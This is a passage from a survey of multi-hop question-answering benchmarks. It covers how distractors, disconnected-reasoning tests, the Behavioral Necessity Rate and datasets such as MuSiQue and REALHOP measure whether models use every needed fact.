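The recovery after training is harder to interpret. The models may have learned to follow the link from Warrier to his employer, or to recognise fakes. The fake paragraph in this example oddly describes a street circuit that sells consulting services, and it wrongly puts Delhi in Maharashtra, Mumbai's state. Jiang and Bansal added real paragraphs containing the borrowed titles so that models couldn't spot fakes by titles that appeared nowhere else, but this doesn't remove other signs of copying. They also checked 50 questions and found no fake that contradicted the correct answer.

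Some questions can't be made to require two passages, even by adding ideal fake paragraphs. One asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut. The paragraph on *The Babadook* says it was her debut and names the producers, so a reader never needs the second paragraph. Jiang and Bansal left comparison questions unchanged because they thought Wikipedia rarely contains a shortcut for them.

### The whole of Wikipedia as a distractor

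When a model has to search all of Wikipedia, more than one paragraph may have the right type of answer. The F1 of Min and colleagues' model fell to about 38 in this open-domain setting. They attribute most of the drop to failed searches, which can happen when a question doesn't name the thing to look up, as with the bonobo question and the one about Buddy Hield's team.

Retrieving 500 paragraphs instead of ten raised F1 only to 39.1, but adding the two needed paragraphs to those 500 raised it to 53.1. The model still read each paragraph separately, yet it found many answers among hundreds of distractors. The low open-domain score is therefore weak evidence that the questions require combining facts from two paragraphs.

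A system searching Wikipedia may still need the Lomako paragraph to learn that it should search for bonobos. But once it has found the bonobo paragraph, it may be able to answer from that paragraph alone.

### False chains and newer models

The fake distractors of 2019 mostly no longer mislead language models. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested three open models on 2,000 of Jiang and Bansal's altered questions. The models' F1 scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Llama-2-70B, for example, scored 53.9 with the original distractors and 54.6 with the fake ones.

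Bhuiya and colleagues therefore made fake paragraphs that form a complete but wrong chain. One original question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The real paragraphs lead to the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, which has 3,677 seats. The researchers changed "home" to "playoff" and had GPT-4 write two linked paragraphs for the altered question. In one, the team played playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in the other, that arena holds 4,500 people. Readers can identify the correct chain only by noticing the word "home" in the original question.

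These fake paragraphs lowered GPT-3.5's F1 from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two fake paragraphs. On other questions, it fell from 91.1 to 77.0 with four.

Much of the drop came from facts that merely resembled the right ones, and only part of it from the false chain linking them. When Bhuiya and colleagues used fake paragraphs that didn't link to each other, Llama-2-70B still lost 12.8 points, compared with 15.6 for linked ones. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with unlinked paragraphs.

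Some of the altered questions may also be unclear. A team can play playoff games at home, so the Maineiacs question arguably has two possible arenas. In a study by Bhuiya and colleagues, five people answered only 70.6% of the questions correctly on average, even though they had multiple-choice options and saw only the relevant sentences. Bhuiya and colleagues concluded that the fakes don't trouble human readers, but the participants didn't answer the same questions without the fakes, so it isn't clear how much the fakes lowered their scores.

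By 2026, these false chains no longer seemed to lower models' accuracy much. Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max, which on average correctly answered 87.8% of 300 of the altered questions and 81.2% of 300 ordinary HotpotQA questions. The two samples contain different questions, so the results don't show that false chains help, but they make a large harmful effect unlikely.

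A newer test, *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026), makes the chains harder by inventing the facts as well. It starts from MuSiQue, a dataset that builds long questions out of simpler ones. One question asked in which county the racing driver Mark Dismore was born. Given only a paragraph that calls the city of Greenfield the seat of Hancock County, a model answered "Hancock County", even though it could not say where Dismore was born. To counter such shortcuts, Yun, Kwon and Kim had a language model replace the true facts with invented ones and add a false chain for each step, with every wrong answer of the same type as the right one.

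Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 was 53.9 on the new questions and 74.0 on MuSiQue, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 49.0 and 70.7. The false chains accounted for less than half of Gemini's drop. In a separate breakdown, the invented facts lowered its exact match by 8.2 points, and adding the false chains lowered it by another 3.1. The invented facts may lower scores because they conflict with what the model learned in training, but errors in the rewritten passages could also lower them. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

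Distractors can lower scores even when a question needs only one passage. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) added passages to long inputs that were related to the question but didn't contain its answer. Accuracy fell on HotpotQA and on three datasets of mostly single-passage questions, and much of the loss came when only a tenth of the distractors were related passages. So when distractors lower a model's accuracy, the model may have been relying on a shortcut, or it may just have had trouble finding the right passage among similar ones.

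High accuracy despite strong distractors is also ambiguous, because a model may already know the answer. *GRASP* (2026), which presents a search system for multi-hop questions, describes HotpotQA as "increasingly viewed as a near-solved dataset", citing the shortcuts found in 2019 and answers that models remember from training. Tao and colleagues argue that noise can make a benchmark harder without showing whether a model used every fact. When they removed one piece of needed evidence, the three models still correctly answered 44.8% of the questions with false chains.

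## Testing whether an answer depends on every fact

Removing one of the needed facts and checking whether the model still gets the answer is a more direct test than adding distractors. The two best-developed measures that do this date from 2020 and 2026. They can score the same model very differently, because one measures whether the model uses facts together and the other measures whether each fact is needed.

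### Sufficient, necessary and connected

The evidence for a question can have three properties that are easy to confuse:

- The facts are sufficient if they establish the answer together. The five sentences marked for the Mother Love Bone question are sufficient, although the one about the band forming in Seattle adds nothing.
- A fact is necessary if nobody can establish the answer from the rest of the text without it.
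- The facts are connected if a reader has to use what one of them says to select or use another.

A question can require several facts without requiring the reader to connect them. One example is the question about what Nachiketa requested as his first boon and how Yama replied. If one passage gives the request and another gives the reply, a full answer needs both. But two people could each read one passage and answer half the question, and their combined answers would be complete.

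Annotations often guarantee only that the marked facts are enough to support the answer. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks with human-marked evidence, distinguishes this sufficient evidence from comprehensive evidence, which includes everything that supports the answer. If a test deletes the marked evidence and the marks aren't comprehensive, an unmarked sentence may still give the answer.

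### The Cold War question

In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) set out to measure whether models connect facts. They thought a full definition of combining facts properly would be too subjective to test, so they looked for a clear sign that a model was not doing this, which they call disconnected reasoning (DiRe).

Their example question is which country gained independence when the Cold War started. The two supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. A reader is meant to take the year from the first fact and use it to find the second. But only one fact in the text is about a country becoming independent at a particular time, so a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War began. It can also find each supporting fact separately, by looking for mentions of the Cold War and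 of independence.

To detect this, Trivedi and colleagues split the supporting facts into two groups and run the model twice:

1. Remove the Cold War fact, leave everything else in place, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that fact back, remove the India fact, and do the same.
3. Keep whichever answer the model gave with more confidence.

If the remaining answer is "India", the model meets the DiRe condition on this question. By design, the merging step only compares two confidence scores, so nothing in one fact can affect how the model reads the other. When the task is to identify the supporting facts, the merging step pools the facts chosen in the two runs.

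Meeting the condition doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly when it had the whole text. A careful person who had to answer without the Cold War fact would also say India, because the text offers no other candidate. Whether a model meets the condition therefore depends on whether the text lets a reader infer the answer with a fact missing, as well as on how the model works.

### Three or more facts

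With two supporting facts, there is only one way to split them. With n facts, each can go into either of two groups, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Swapping the groups doesn't change the split, so this counts every split twice, and one of the remaining arrangements leaves a group empty. The number of splits is therefore:

2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

That makes three splits for three facts and seven for four. Trivedi and colleagues test all of them, because a model may connect some facts and not others. Suppose a question needs facts A, B and C, and a model uses A to find B but finds C on its own. The model will fail on any split that separates A from B, so it will appear to connect all three facts. Only the split with A and B on one side and C on the other shows that the model doesn't connect C to the other facts.

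A model counts as disconnected on a question if any split of the facts yields the right answer. A four-fact question can be split seven ways, giving the model seven chances to be right by luck, so the measure is harsher on questions that need more facts. This doesn't affect HotpotQA, because Trivedi and colleagues treated each of the two needed paragraphs as one fact, which allows only one split.

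### How much of XLNet's score needed connected facts

Trivedi and colleagues applied the test to XLNet, a language model from 2019, and to their own version of the original HotpotQA baseline. For each question, they took the lower of the model's ordinary score and its score after the split and merger. The average of these lower scores is the part of the model's F1 that it could have earned without connecting the paragraphs.

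XLNet had an answer F1 of 71.9 in the distractor setting. Only 17.5 of those points depended on having both paragraphs together, and it kept the other 54.4 when the paragraphs were separated. The much simpler baseline had an F1 of 60.2, and about as many of its points depended on having both. Almost all of XLNet's improvement over the baseline therefore came from answers that a model could reach without connecting the two paragraphs. The pattern was similar when models also had to pick out the right paragraphs. XLNet's combined score was 14 points higher than the baseline's, but the part that depended on having both paragraphs together was only three points higher.

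A model may fail after a deletion just because it has never seen a text with a needed paragraph missing. To allow for this, Trivedi and colleagues ran the test without extra training and again after briefly training each model on 1% or 5% of the altered questions. The results hardly changed. The team also tested a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so couldn't connect paragraphs. Its score was nearly the same before and after the split, as it should be if the test works.

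Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, found a somewhat larger connected part in four systems, one of them also built on XLNet. The systems' answer F1 scores were between 71.7 and 76.2 on HotpotQA and 26 or 27 points lower on the split version, between 44.5 and 50.3, so each system still kept more than 60% of its score.

These figures probably understate how often the models connected facts. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the test is unfair to a model that already knows one of the facts. A model that remembers that the Cold War began in 1947 can connect that year to India's independence even after the Cold War fact is removed. Lucky guesses also count as disconnected reasoning.

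Some of the shortfall also comes from the questions. For example, the Kaiser Ventures question can be answered from one paragraph, so answering it that way isn't an error. The 17.5 points are a result for XLNet on HotpotQA and don't show how well XLNet could connect facts if every question required it.

### Noticing that a fact is missing

A person who connects the two facts in the Cold War question would notice if one were missing, but a disconnected model can answer without detecting the gap. In the example from Trivedi and colleagues, the text also mentions a war that began in 1950. If the Cold War fact is removed, a disconnected model picks this war as the next best match and still answers "India", even though the years 1950 and 1947 don't match.

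Trivedi and colleagues turned this difference into a harder version of the dataset, which they call a contrastive support sufficiency test. For each HotpotQA question, the model sees three versions of the text, each with nine of the original ten paragraphs:

| Paragraph removed | What the model must do |
|---|---|
| One that isn't needed | Say that the text is sufficient, and answer |
| One needed paragraph | Say that the text is insufficient |
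| The other needed paragraph | Say that the text is insufficient |

A question with n supporting facts has 2ⁿ − 1 versions, one complete and the rest with some of the facts missing, so a question with two facts has three versions. Removing an unneeded paragraph from the complete version keeps the number of paragraphs equal, so a model can't spot the incomplete versions by counting. The model gets credit for its answer only if it correctly judges all three versions as "sufficient" or "insufficient", so a model that always gives the same judgment scores zero.

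This lowered the score a model could reach through disconnected reasoning. To estimate that score, Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to answer without connecting paragraphs. Its F1 was 59.8 on ordinary HotpotQA and 40.7 on the sufficiency version. On a stricter measure that includes picking out the right sentences, the same kind of model scored 47 on a version with Jiang and Bansal's fake distractors, 36 on the sufficiency version, and 33 on a version that combined the two methods.

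Requiring a model to get all three versions of a question right barely lowered its score when only an unneeded paragraph had been removed from each, so the all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the drop.

But a model can pass many of these tests without combining facts from different paragraphs. The XLNet that read one paragraph at a time still had an F1 of 44.1, down from 67.4. It counted the paragraphs that looked like evidence for the question and classified the text as sufficient if there were at least two. This method works whenever the text has no convincing substitute for the missing paragraph. It fails on the Cold War question only because the war of 1950 looks like the missing fact.

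The test also assumes that removing either needed paragraph makes the text insufficient. To check this, Trivedi and colleagues asked crowd workers whether one needed paragraph and one distractor were enough to answer a question. The workers judged them enough for only two of 115 questions. This is surprisingly low, because Min and colleagues had judged that a third of HotpotQA's bridge questions were plainly single-hop or had redundant evidence. The crowd workers may have wanted the text to confirm every detail in the question, while Min and colleagues accepted any paragraph that pointed to the right answer. By the looser standard, the test wrongly penalises a model for classifying one paragraph as enough to answer the Kaiser Ventures question.

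*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested leading language models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, on HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a set of questions about current facts. When the supplied text was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. They also answered correctly in 35% to 62% of these cases, so a correct answer was poor evidence that the text contained everything needed.

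Training can change this behavior. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* compares copies of a small model trained in different ways. The copy trained only on texts with sufficient evidence never declined to answer, even when a fact was missing. The copy also trained on texts with insufficient evidence declined 93.4% of the time when the evidence was insufficient.

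### Signs left by a deletion

A model that correctly reports a missing fact may have detected only that the text is less relevant to the question. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simple program that measured keyword matches, word overlap and length, and did no reasoning. For each MuSiQue question, the program compared the complete set of passages with a set that lacked one needed passage. It rated the complete set higher in 92.2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

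Han and colleagues then broke the chain without deleting anything. In the question about Buddy Hield's team, this would mean leaving Hield's name in the tournament paragraph but replacing it with another player's in the paragraph that names the team. The text would be just as relevant to the question, but it would no longer show which team Hield plays for. The simple program's success rate fell to 56.8%.

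This method also leaves traces, because an unexpected name makes a passage read slightly oddly. One scorer used a language model to rate how likely each passage's wording was, without relating it to any other passage. It picked out the original version in 99.7% of HotpotQA pairs. Han and colleagues conclude that even a nearly perfect score on such a test doesn't necessarily show that a model followed the chain.

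In the version by Trivedi and colleagues, a model judges each text separately instead of comparing two, which makes these traces harder to use. But the traces remain, and a model trained on thousands of such texts could learn to recognise them.

### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

Tao and colleagues left out both the merging step and the judgement about sufficiency. Their Behavioral Necessity Rate, or BNR, measures how often removing a piece of evidence stops a model from giving the right answer. They first give the model the full text and keep only the questions it answers correctly. They then remove one piece of evidence, ask again, put it back, and repeat this for each of the other pieces. For each question:

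necessity = deletions after which the model no longer answers correctly ÷ deletions tried

The BNR is the average of this fraction over the questions that the model answered correctly with the full text. For example, there might be three such questions. The model fails after each of the two deletions on a two-fact question, after one of the two on another two-fact question, and after one of the four on a four-fact question. The BNR is then (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) ÷ 3, or about 58%. Every question has the same weight, however many facts it needs.

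The BNR and the DiRe condition can treat the same behavior differently. For a question with two facts, they compare as follows:

| What the model needs for the right answer | DiRe condition | BNR |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | Connected | 100% |
| Only the fact containing the answer | Disconnected, if its answer with that fact is the more confident one | 50% |
| Either fact, but not both | Disconnected | 0% |
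| Neither fact | Disconnected | 0% |

A BNR of 50% can therefore come from a model that never connects two facts.

### The audit of three current models

Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 300 questions from HotpotQA, 300 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 790 from MuSiQue. They also used 300 questions from each of two sets with false chains: Bhuiya and colleagues' altered HotpotQA questions and FalseCoTQA, a version of MuSiQue.

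A model might fail after a deletion just because the text has changed. As a control, Tao and colleagues also removed a similar amount of text that wasn't evidence. The table gives averages for the three models, in percent:

| Dataset | Correct with full text | Correct after control deletion | Correct after removing one piece of evidence | BNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 | 16.6 |
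| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 | 17.0 |
| MuSiQue | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 | 27.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| HotpotQA with false chains | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

The three models were close together. On HotpotQA, their rates ranged only from 15.6% to 17.2%.

On the three standard datasets, control deletions left average accuracy almost unchanged, so the drop after removing evidence comes mainly from losing the evidence. Some individual answers did change, but changes from right to wrong were largely offset by changes from wrong to right. In a separate check on MuSiQue questions that the models had answered correctly, 2% to 3% of answers became wrong after a control deletion, compared with 24% to 27% after removing evidence. A few points of any BNR may therefore be unrelated to the missing fact.

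### What a rate of 17% implies

A model that needed only the passage containing the answer would have a BNR of about 50% on two-fact questions, because it would fail when that passage was missing and succeed when the other passage was missing. The rate on HotpotQA is far lower, at 16.6%, so answering from one passage can't be the whole explanation.

The 50% is slightly too high for HotpotQA, because some answers appear in both paragraphs. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (2026) reports that in 502 of 700 HotpotQA questions, exactly one of the two needed paragraphs contained the answer. If neither deletion changed a model's result on any of the other 198 questions, its BNR would be 502/700 × 50%, or about 36%, still more than twice the observed rate.

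MuSiQue needs a different figure because many of its questions have more than two facts. Of the 790 questions, 430 have two, 244 have three and 116 have four. A model that needed only the passage with the answer would fail after one deletion in two, three or four:

(430 × 1/2 + 244 × 1/3 + 116 × 1/4) ÷ 790 = 41%

The observed 27.4% is below this as well.

The HotpotQA rate also limits how many questions can have needed both facts. Let x be the share of correctly answered questions on which the model failed after both deletions, and y the share on which it failed after only one. Then:

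x + y/2 = 16.6%

On average, the models needed both pieces of evidence for at most 16.6% of the questions they had answered correctly. For at least 66.8%, they gave the right answer whichever piece was missing.

Few HotpotQA questions would therefore pass the filter that *Demystifying deep search* (2025) describes for a newer benchmark. The benchmark's designers kept a question only if a language model failed to answer it correctly whenever they removed any one piece of evidence.

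If a model still gives the answer after the passage that states it is removed, it must be getting the answer from somewhere else, and there are three likely sources.

The models may have learned many of the answers in training, since all three datasets draw on Wikipedia. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) reports that even the small model Qwen-3 8B answered 22% of 200 HotpotQA questions correctly with no text, compared with 58% with retrieved passages.

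Another is evidence that the deletion left behind. For MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues removed a whole paragraph. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, they removed only the marked sentences under one title and left the rest of that paragraph. If an unmarked sentence about Buddy Hield also mentioned the Sacramento Kings, removing the marked one would change nothing. This difference may explain part of the gap between MuSiQue and the other two datasets. Trivedi and colleagues found two cases in 115 where a whole distractor could replace a needed paragraph in HotpotQA, so such distractors seem to be rare there.

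The third is guessing. The models had instructions to give only the answer, with no option to decline. On a question about which of two people was born first, a model that needed both dates would still be right about half the time after losing one. Its BNR on such questions would be 50%, even though it had compared the dates properly with the full text. But only about a fifth of HotpotQA's questions are comparisons. If a model needed both facts for every question and guessed only on comparisons, its BNR would still be about 90%, so this kind of guessing can't account for much of the shortfall.

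The rates for the altered questions support the view that the results depend heavily on what is left in the text. When a false chain is present and one of the true facts is removed, the text still leads to a complete but wrong answer. The models then failed about half of the questions they had answered correctly with the full text. The altered and ordinary HotpotQA questions came from different samples, but a gap of more than 30 points in BNR is too large to be chance. When Tao and colleagues rebuilt the MuSiQue questions with invented names and competing chains, the average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%.

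A low BNR doesn't necessarily mean that a model reads poorly, since already knowing more of the answers also lowers it. Jain and Vedam removed one retrieved passage per question, usually one that the model had listed as used. Qwen-3 8B's accuracy fell by about half, from 58.5% to 28.5%. The much stronger GPT-5.2, tested on a smaller sample, kept about 70% of its accuracy, falling from 69% to 48%.

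### When either fact will do

Removing one fact at a time can also miss a model's dependence on the text. If two passages can each support the answer, a model may still answer correctly without either one but fail without both. Jain and Vedam removed the two supporting passages separately and then together for 51 HotpotQA questions. Removing one passage lowered Qwen-3 8B's F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.205, and removing the other lowered it by 0.186. Removing both lowered it by 0.493, more than the sum of the two separate drops.

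For seven questions (13.7%), the model answered correctly after either deletion alone but failed after both. One of these questions was about a book series, and its evidence was an article on *Animorphs* and another on *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. The model named the right series when it had either article, but a wrong one when it had neither. The BNR for this question would be 0%, the same as for a question answered entirely from memory.

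If either article is enough to answer the question, the question doesn't need both, and a rate of 0% correctly reflects that. A low BNR therefore can't show by itself that a model ignored the text. Removing all the evidence at once would help to determine whether it did.

### The output and the process behind it

Tao and colleagues state that the BNR measures whether a model still answers correctly after a fact is deleted, not whether the model used that fact internally. The two can differ because a model may have more than one way to reach an answer.

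On the bonobo question, for example, a model given the full text might use the Lomako paragraph as intended. Without that paragraph, it could still pick out the bonobo as the only animal with a former name. The BNR would then count the paragraph as unnecessary, even though the model had used it.

A high rate can also mislead, because a model can need every passage without connecting them. For example, a model that answers the question about Nachiketa's request and Yama's reply will give an incomplete answer if either passage is missing, so its BNR is 100% even if it only copied half of the answer from each passage.

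## Building questions that require every fact

HotpotQA had workers write questions from pairs of paragraphs, but models can answer many of those questions with one fact missing. Other datasets generate questions from a knowledge base or join simple questions that were already tested. Joining tested questions makes shortcuts much harder, though current models still answer many of the joined questions with a fact missing. Newer datasets therefore also use invented facts and add complete chains of facts that lead to wrong answers.

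### Asking workers

A worker who reads two paragraphs can think of questions that no template would produce and word them naturally. But the worker can't easily tell whether a model will need both paragraphs, because that also depends on the distractors, which HotpotQA's program chose afterwards.

Jiang and Bansal advise against making the last part of a question too specific, because detailed wording tends to match the text around the answer. Their question about Kasper Schmeichel's father has this fault because it mentions a 1992 IFFHS vote.

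Writing questions by hand also becomes impractical as the number of hops grows because, as Yu and colleagues note, the number of combinations rises so quickly. A thousand paragraphs make about 500,000 pairs but 41 billion groups of four, and very few of those groups would suit a sensible question.

### Composing from a knowledge base

A program can search these combinations if the facts are already in a database. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of about 192,000 questions made this way. The questions were built from templates and facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The text for each question comes from the matching Wikipedia articles.

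| Type | Example | Articles needed | Questions, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional | Who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*? | 2 | 87,000 |
| Comparison | Was Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln born first? | 2 | 58,000 |
| Bridge-comparison | Which film's director was born first, *La La Land*'s or *Tenet*'s? | 4 | 40,000 |
| Inference | Who was Abraham Lincoln's maternal grandfather? | 2 | 7,500 |

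For the inference questions, the designers used 28 rules about how relations combine, such as the rule that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather. The program can go from Lincoln to his mother and then to her father, although the question mentions neither step. Each question also comes with the database facts that lead to its answer, so researchers can check a system's intermediate steps.

A model that read one paragraph at a time had an F1 of 55.9 on these questions, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. The lower score is an improvement, but the templates introduced a new weakness. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) trained a model that was given the paragraphs but not the question. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it identified the needed paragraphs with an F1 of 92.0 and answered the questions with an F1 of 50.1. It had probably learned to recognize the kind of paragraphs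 that are needed together, since two films and their directors stand out among unrelated articles.

The database and the text can also conflict. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, eight of 100 sampled questions had a mismatch between Wikidata and Wikipedia.

### Joining simple questions

Trivedi and colleagues built the MuSiQue dataset from simple questions in five existing datasets, including SQuAD. Each question came with a paragraph that answers it. Their program could join two questions if the answer to one was a named person, place or thing that the other mentioned.

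"Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) can be combined by replacing Nujoma's name with a description, which gives "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The two original questions had to be answered from different paragraphs, and the answer to the second could not appear in the first.

The program could extend this to three or four steps. Trivedi and colleagues represent each result as a question graph, in which the points are simple questions and an arrow from one to another means that the later question needs the earlier answer. The dataset has six shapes:

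| Steps | Shape | What the example asks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A chain | Who succeeded the first President of Namibia |
| 3 | A chain | The currency used where Billy Giles died |
| 3 | Two separate steps lead to the last | When the business that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in Horndean's country |
| 4 | A chain | When Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of the woman who introduced Louis XVI style at court died |
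| 4 | Two separate steps lead to the third, which leads to the fourth | How many Germans live in the South American country that Portugal once ruled, with both places described indirectly |
| 4 | A chain of two steps and one separate step lead to the last | When the people who captured Malakoff reached the region around Philipsburg |

When a program joins simple questions into a longer one, the longer question inherits any faults they contain. If 5% of the simple questions were faulty, about 19% of four-step questions would contain at least one fault. Trivedi and colleagues therefore removed every simple question that none of five trained models could answer even partly. They also used three checks to confirm that both questions in a pair referred to the same person or thing. Human workers later rejected only 8% of the pairs.

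### When a shortcut pays

MuSiQue's designers wanted following every step to be the best way to get a high score. Suppose a model answers each step correctly with probability p, and the steps succeed or fail independently. Its chance of getting through all k steps is at most

pᵏ

Now suppose the model ignores the earlier steps and guesses the answer to the last one with probability r. This chance doesn't fall as the question gets longer, so the shortcut pays unless

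r < pᵏ

With p = 0.8 and k = 4, a model that follows the steps succeeds at most 41% of the time (0.8⁴), so it does better by guessing the last step if it can do so with probability r = 0.5. On a two-step question, the model would succeed 64% of the time by following the steps, so guessing would lower its score. A guessable last step can therefore do little harm in a short question but make a long one useless for testing whether models follow the steps.

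The results for MuSiQue fit this argument fairly well. One model split each question into simple ones and answered them in turn. Its F1 was 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. If we treat F1 as a success rate, a model with p = 0.76 would score about 58, 44 and 33. Another model read the question and all the paragraphs at once and scored about 42 regardless of the number of steps. It beat the step-by-step model on four-step questions, so a shortcut may still have helped on the longest questions, despite the designers' efforts to prevent one.

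### Masking an earlier answer

To keep r low, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether a model could answer the later question in each pair without the earlier answer. They call the later question the tail and the earlier one the head. In the Namibia example, they would hide the name in the tail, leaving "Who succeeded [blank]?", and give the model the paragraph about Nujoma's successor mixed with nine distractors. If the model still finds Pohamba, it can answer the tail without first answering the head.

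One HotpotQA question asks about the satirical novel that made the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. It would fail this test because its text mentions only one person best known for a satirical novel.

The test used two copies of Longformer, a language model that can read long texts. A tail passed if the models' average answer F1 was at most 0.25, or if it was at most 0.75 and the models did not reliably find the right paragraph. Only 26.5% of tails passed. So when a program joined two questions just because one mentioned the other's answer, the later question usually didn't need the earlier one.

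A head question has no earlier answer to hide, so the researchers hid its paragraph instead. They kept 74.5% of the head questions, removing those that the models could mostly answer from memory.

A model limited to one paragraph had an F1 of 59.2 when the dataset was built without the masking filters, and 32.0 on the finished dataset. But passing a filter means only that a particular model failed. When Trivedi and colleagues trained new models on the finished dataset and repeated the test, only 79.0% of the tails in the validation set passed again.

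### Distractors and unanswerable twins

Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, the program removed the intermediate answers from the simple questions and searched with the remaining text, so a paragraph could not match just because it named an intermediate answer such as Sam Nujoma. It searched only paragraphs that answered other simple questions in the pool.

When the distractors came from the whole of Wikipedia, a model that wasn't given the question could still pick out the needed paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4, apparently because paragraphs that people had written questions about looked different from the rest. Drawing every distractor from such paragraphs instead reduced that model's F1 to zero.

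The researchers also had to keep training and test questions apart. One simple question could appear in as many as 100 longer ones, so a model might be tested on a last step it had already learned in training. They therefore split the data so that no simple question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set appears in the other sets. With an ordinary random split, the model that read only one paragraph scored an F1 of 85.1, and a model that was not given the question scored 69.5.

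After all this filtering, 17 trained workers turned the graphs into natural English questions. They earned 25 to 60 cents a question, about $11,000 in total. People still worded the questions in MuSiQue, but a program had already chosen the facts and tested whether they depended on each other.

The finished dataset has 24,814 questions, of which 16,899 have two steps, 5,910 have three and 2,005 have four. A second version gives each question an unanswerable twin. To make one, the program chooses a step and leaves out every paragraph that mentions that step's answer. This is stricter than removing only the marked evidence. If the program chose the first step of the Namibia question, no paragraph in the twin would mention Nujoma.

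A model gets credit only if it correctly judges which of the two paired versions of a question has enough text to answer it. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model's F1 fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. The labels have some errors. One researcher checked 50 examples and disagreed with the labels on five.

### Shortcuts on the three datasets

Trivedi and colleagues compared MuSiQue with the two older datasets, using 20,000 training questions from each. The table gives answer F1 scores for models that could not read properly, and for people:

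| What the reader had | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| The text without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| The question without the text | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| The needed facts in separate groups | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Everything (people) | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

MuSiQue was much harder to answer with every shortcut, but people scored only about six points lower on it than on HotpotQA. The best ordinary model had an F1 of 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points below people, whereas the best model on 2WikiMultiHopQA was only three points below people.

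The comparison is slightly unfair to the older datasets, because MuSiQue's filters removed questions that Longformer could answer by a shortcut, and Longformer was also part of the models compared. But an older kind of network that didn't use Longformer scored only 13.6 on MuSiQue, so the dataset was also hard for models unlike those used in the filters.

Current models answer most MuSiQue questions correctly. The three that Tao and colleagues tested in 2026 scored between 86.1% and 88.7% on 790 questions. A judge model graded the answers, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the human F1 of 78.

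But their average Behavioral Necessity Rate was only 27.4%, so they seldom needed every paragraph. The 2021 filters couldn't prevent this because they removed questions that Longformer could answer from memory, and newer models can answer far more questions that way.

### Letting a language model compose

A language model can now do the joining as well. *BRIEF* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to create training data for a system that shortens retrieved documents. The researchers gave a model two or three documents and a list of common relations, such as who wrote something or which continent it is on, and asked it to write a question that linked the documents. The model then split its question into simple ones. The researchers kept the original question only if the text contained a helpful statement for each simple one and those statements came from different documents.

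This takes little work, but the check is weaker than MuSiQue's. It shows that useful facts are in different documents but doesn't test whether a model could answer without one of them. With no documents, the model Flan-UL2 got 29.0% and 27.3% of answers exactly right on two sets made this way, compared with 5.6% on MuSiQue. Questions about continents may partly explain the higher scores, since they have few possible answers.

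### REALHOP: new names and competing paths

Tao and colleagues designed REALHOP to stop models from recalling the answer or picking the only plausible candidate. It takes an existing question and rebuilds its evidence in three ways.

First, a model replaces the people, works and places in the question and its chain of facts with invented ones. In the paper's example, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, a manuscript called *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*, and North Museum becomes Harbor Museum. A question might ask which museum displays the manuscript written by Evan Hale's son. It can't be answered from memory, because the answer exists only in the supplied text.

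REALHOP also splits some facts into premises that a reader must combine. For example, the text might convey that Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters* by listing the manuscript under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue and elsewhere giving Harbor Museum as the venue for E7. REALHOP does this for at least half of the steps in each chain, always including the last.

Finally, the program adds complete paths to wrong answers. For example, it adds that Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is on display at West Museum. A model that looks for any manuscript in any museum now has two candidates, and only the family relationship shows which is right. In MuSiQue's terms, this lowers r, because a model that guesses at the last step has to choose between several museums.

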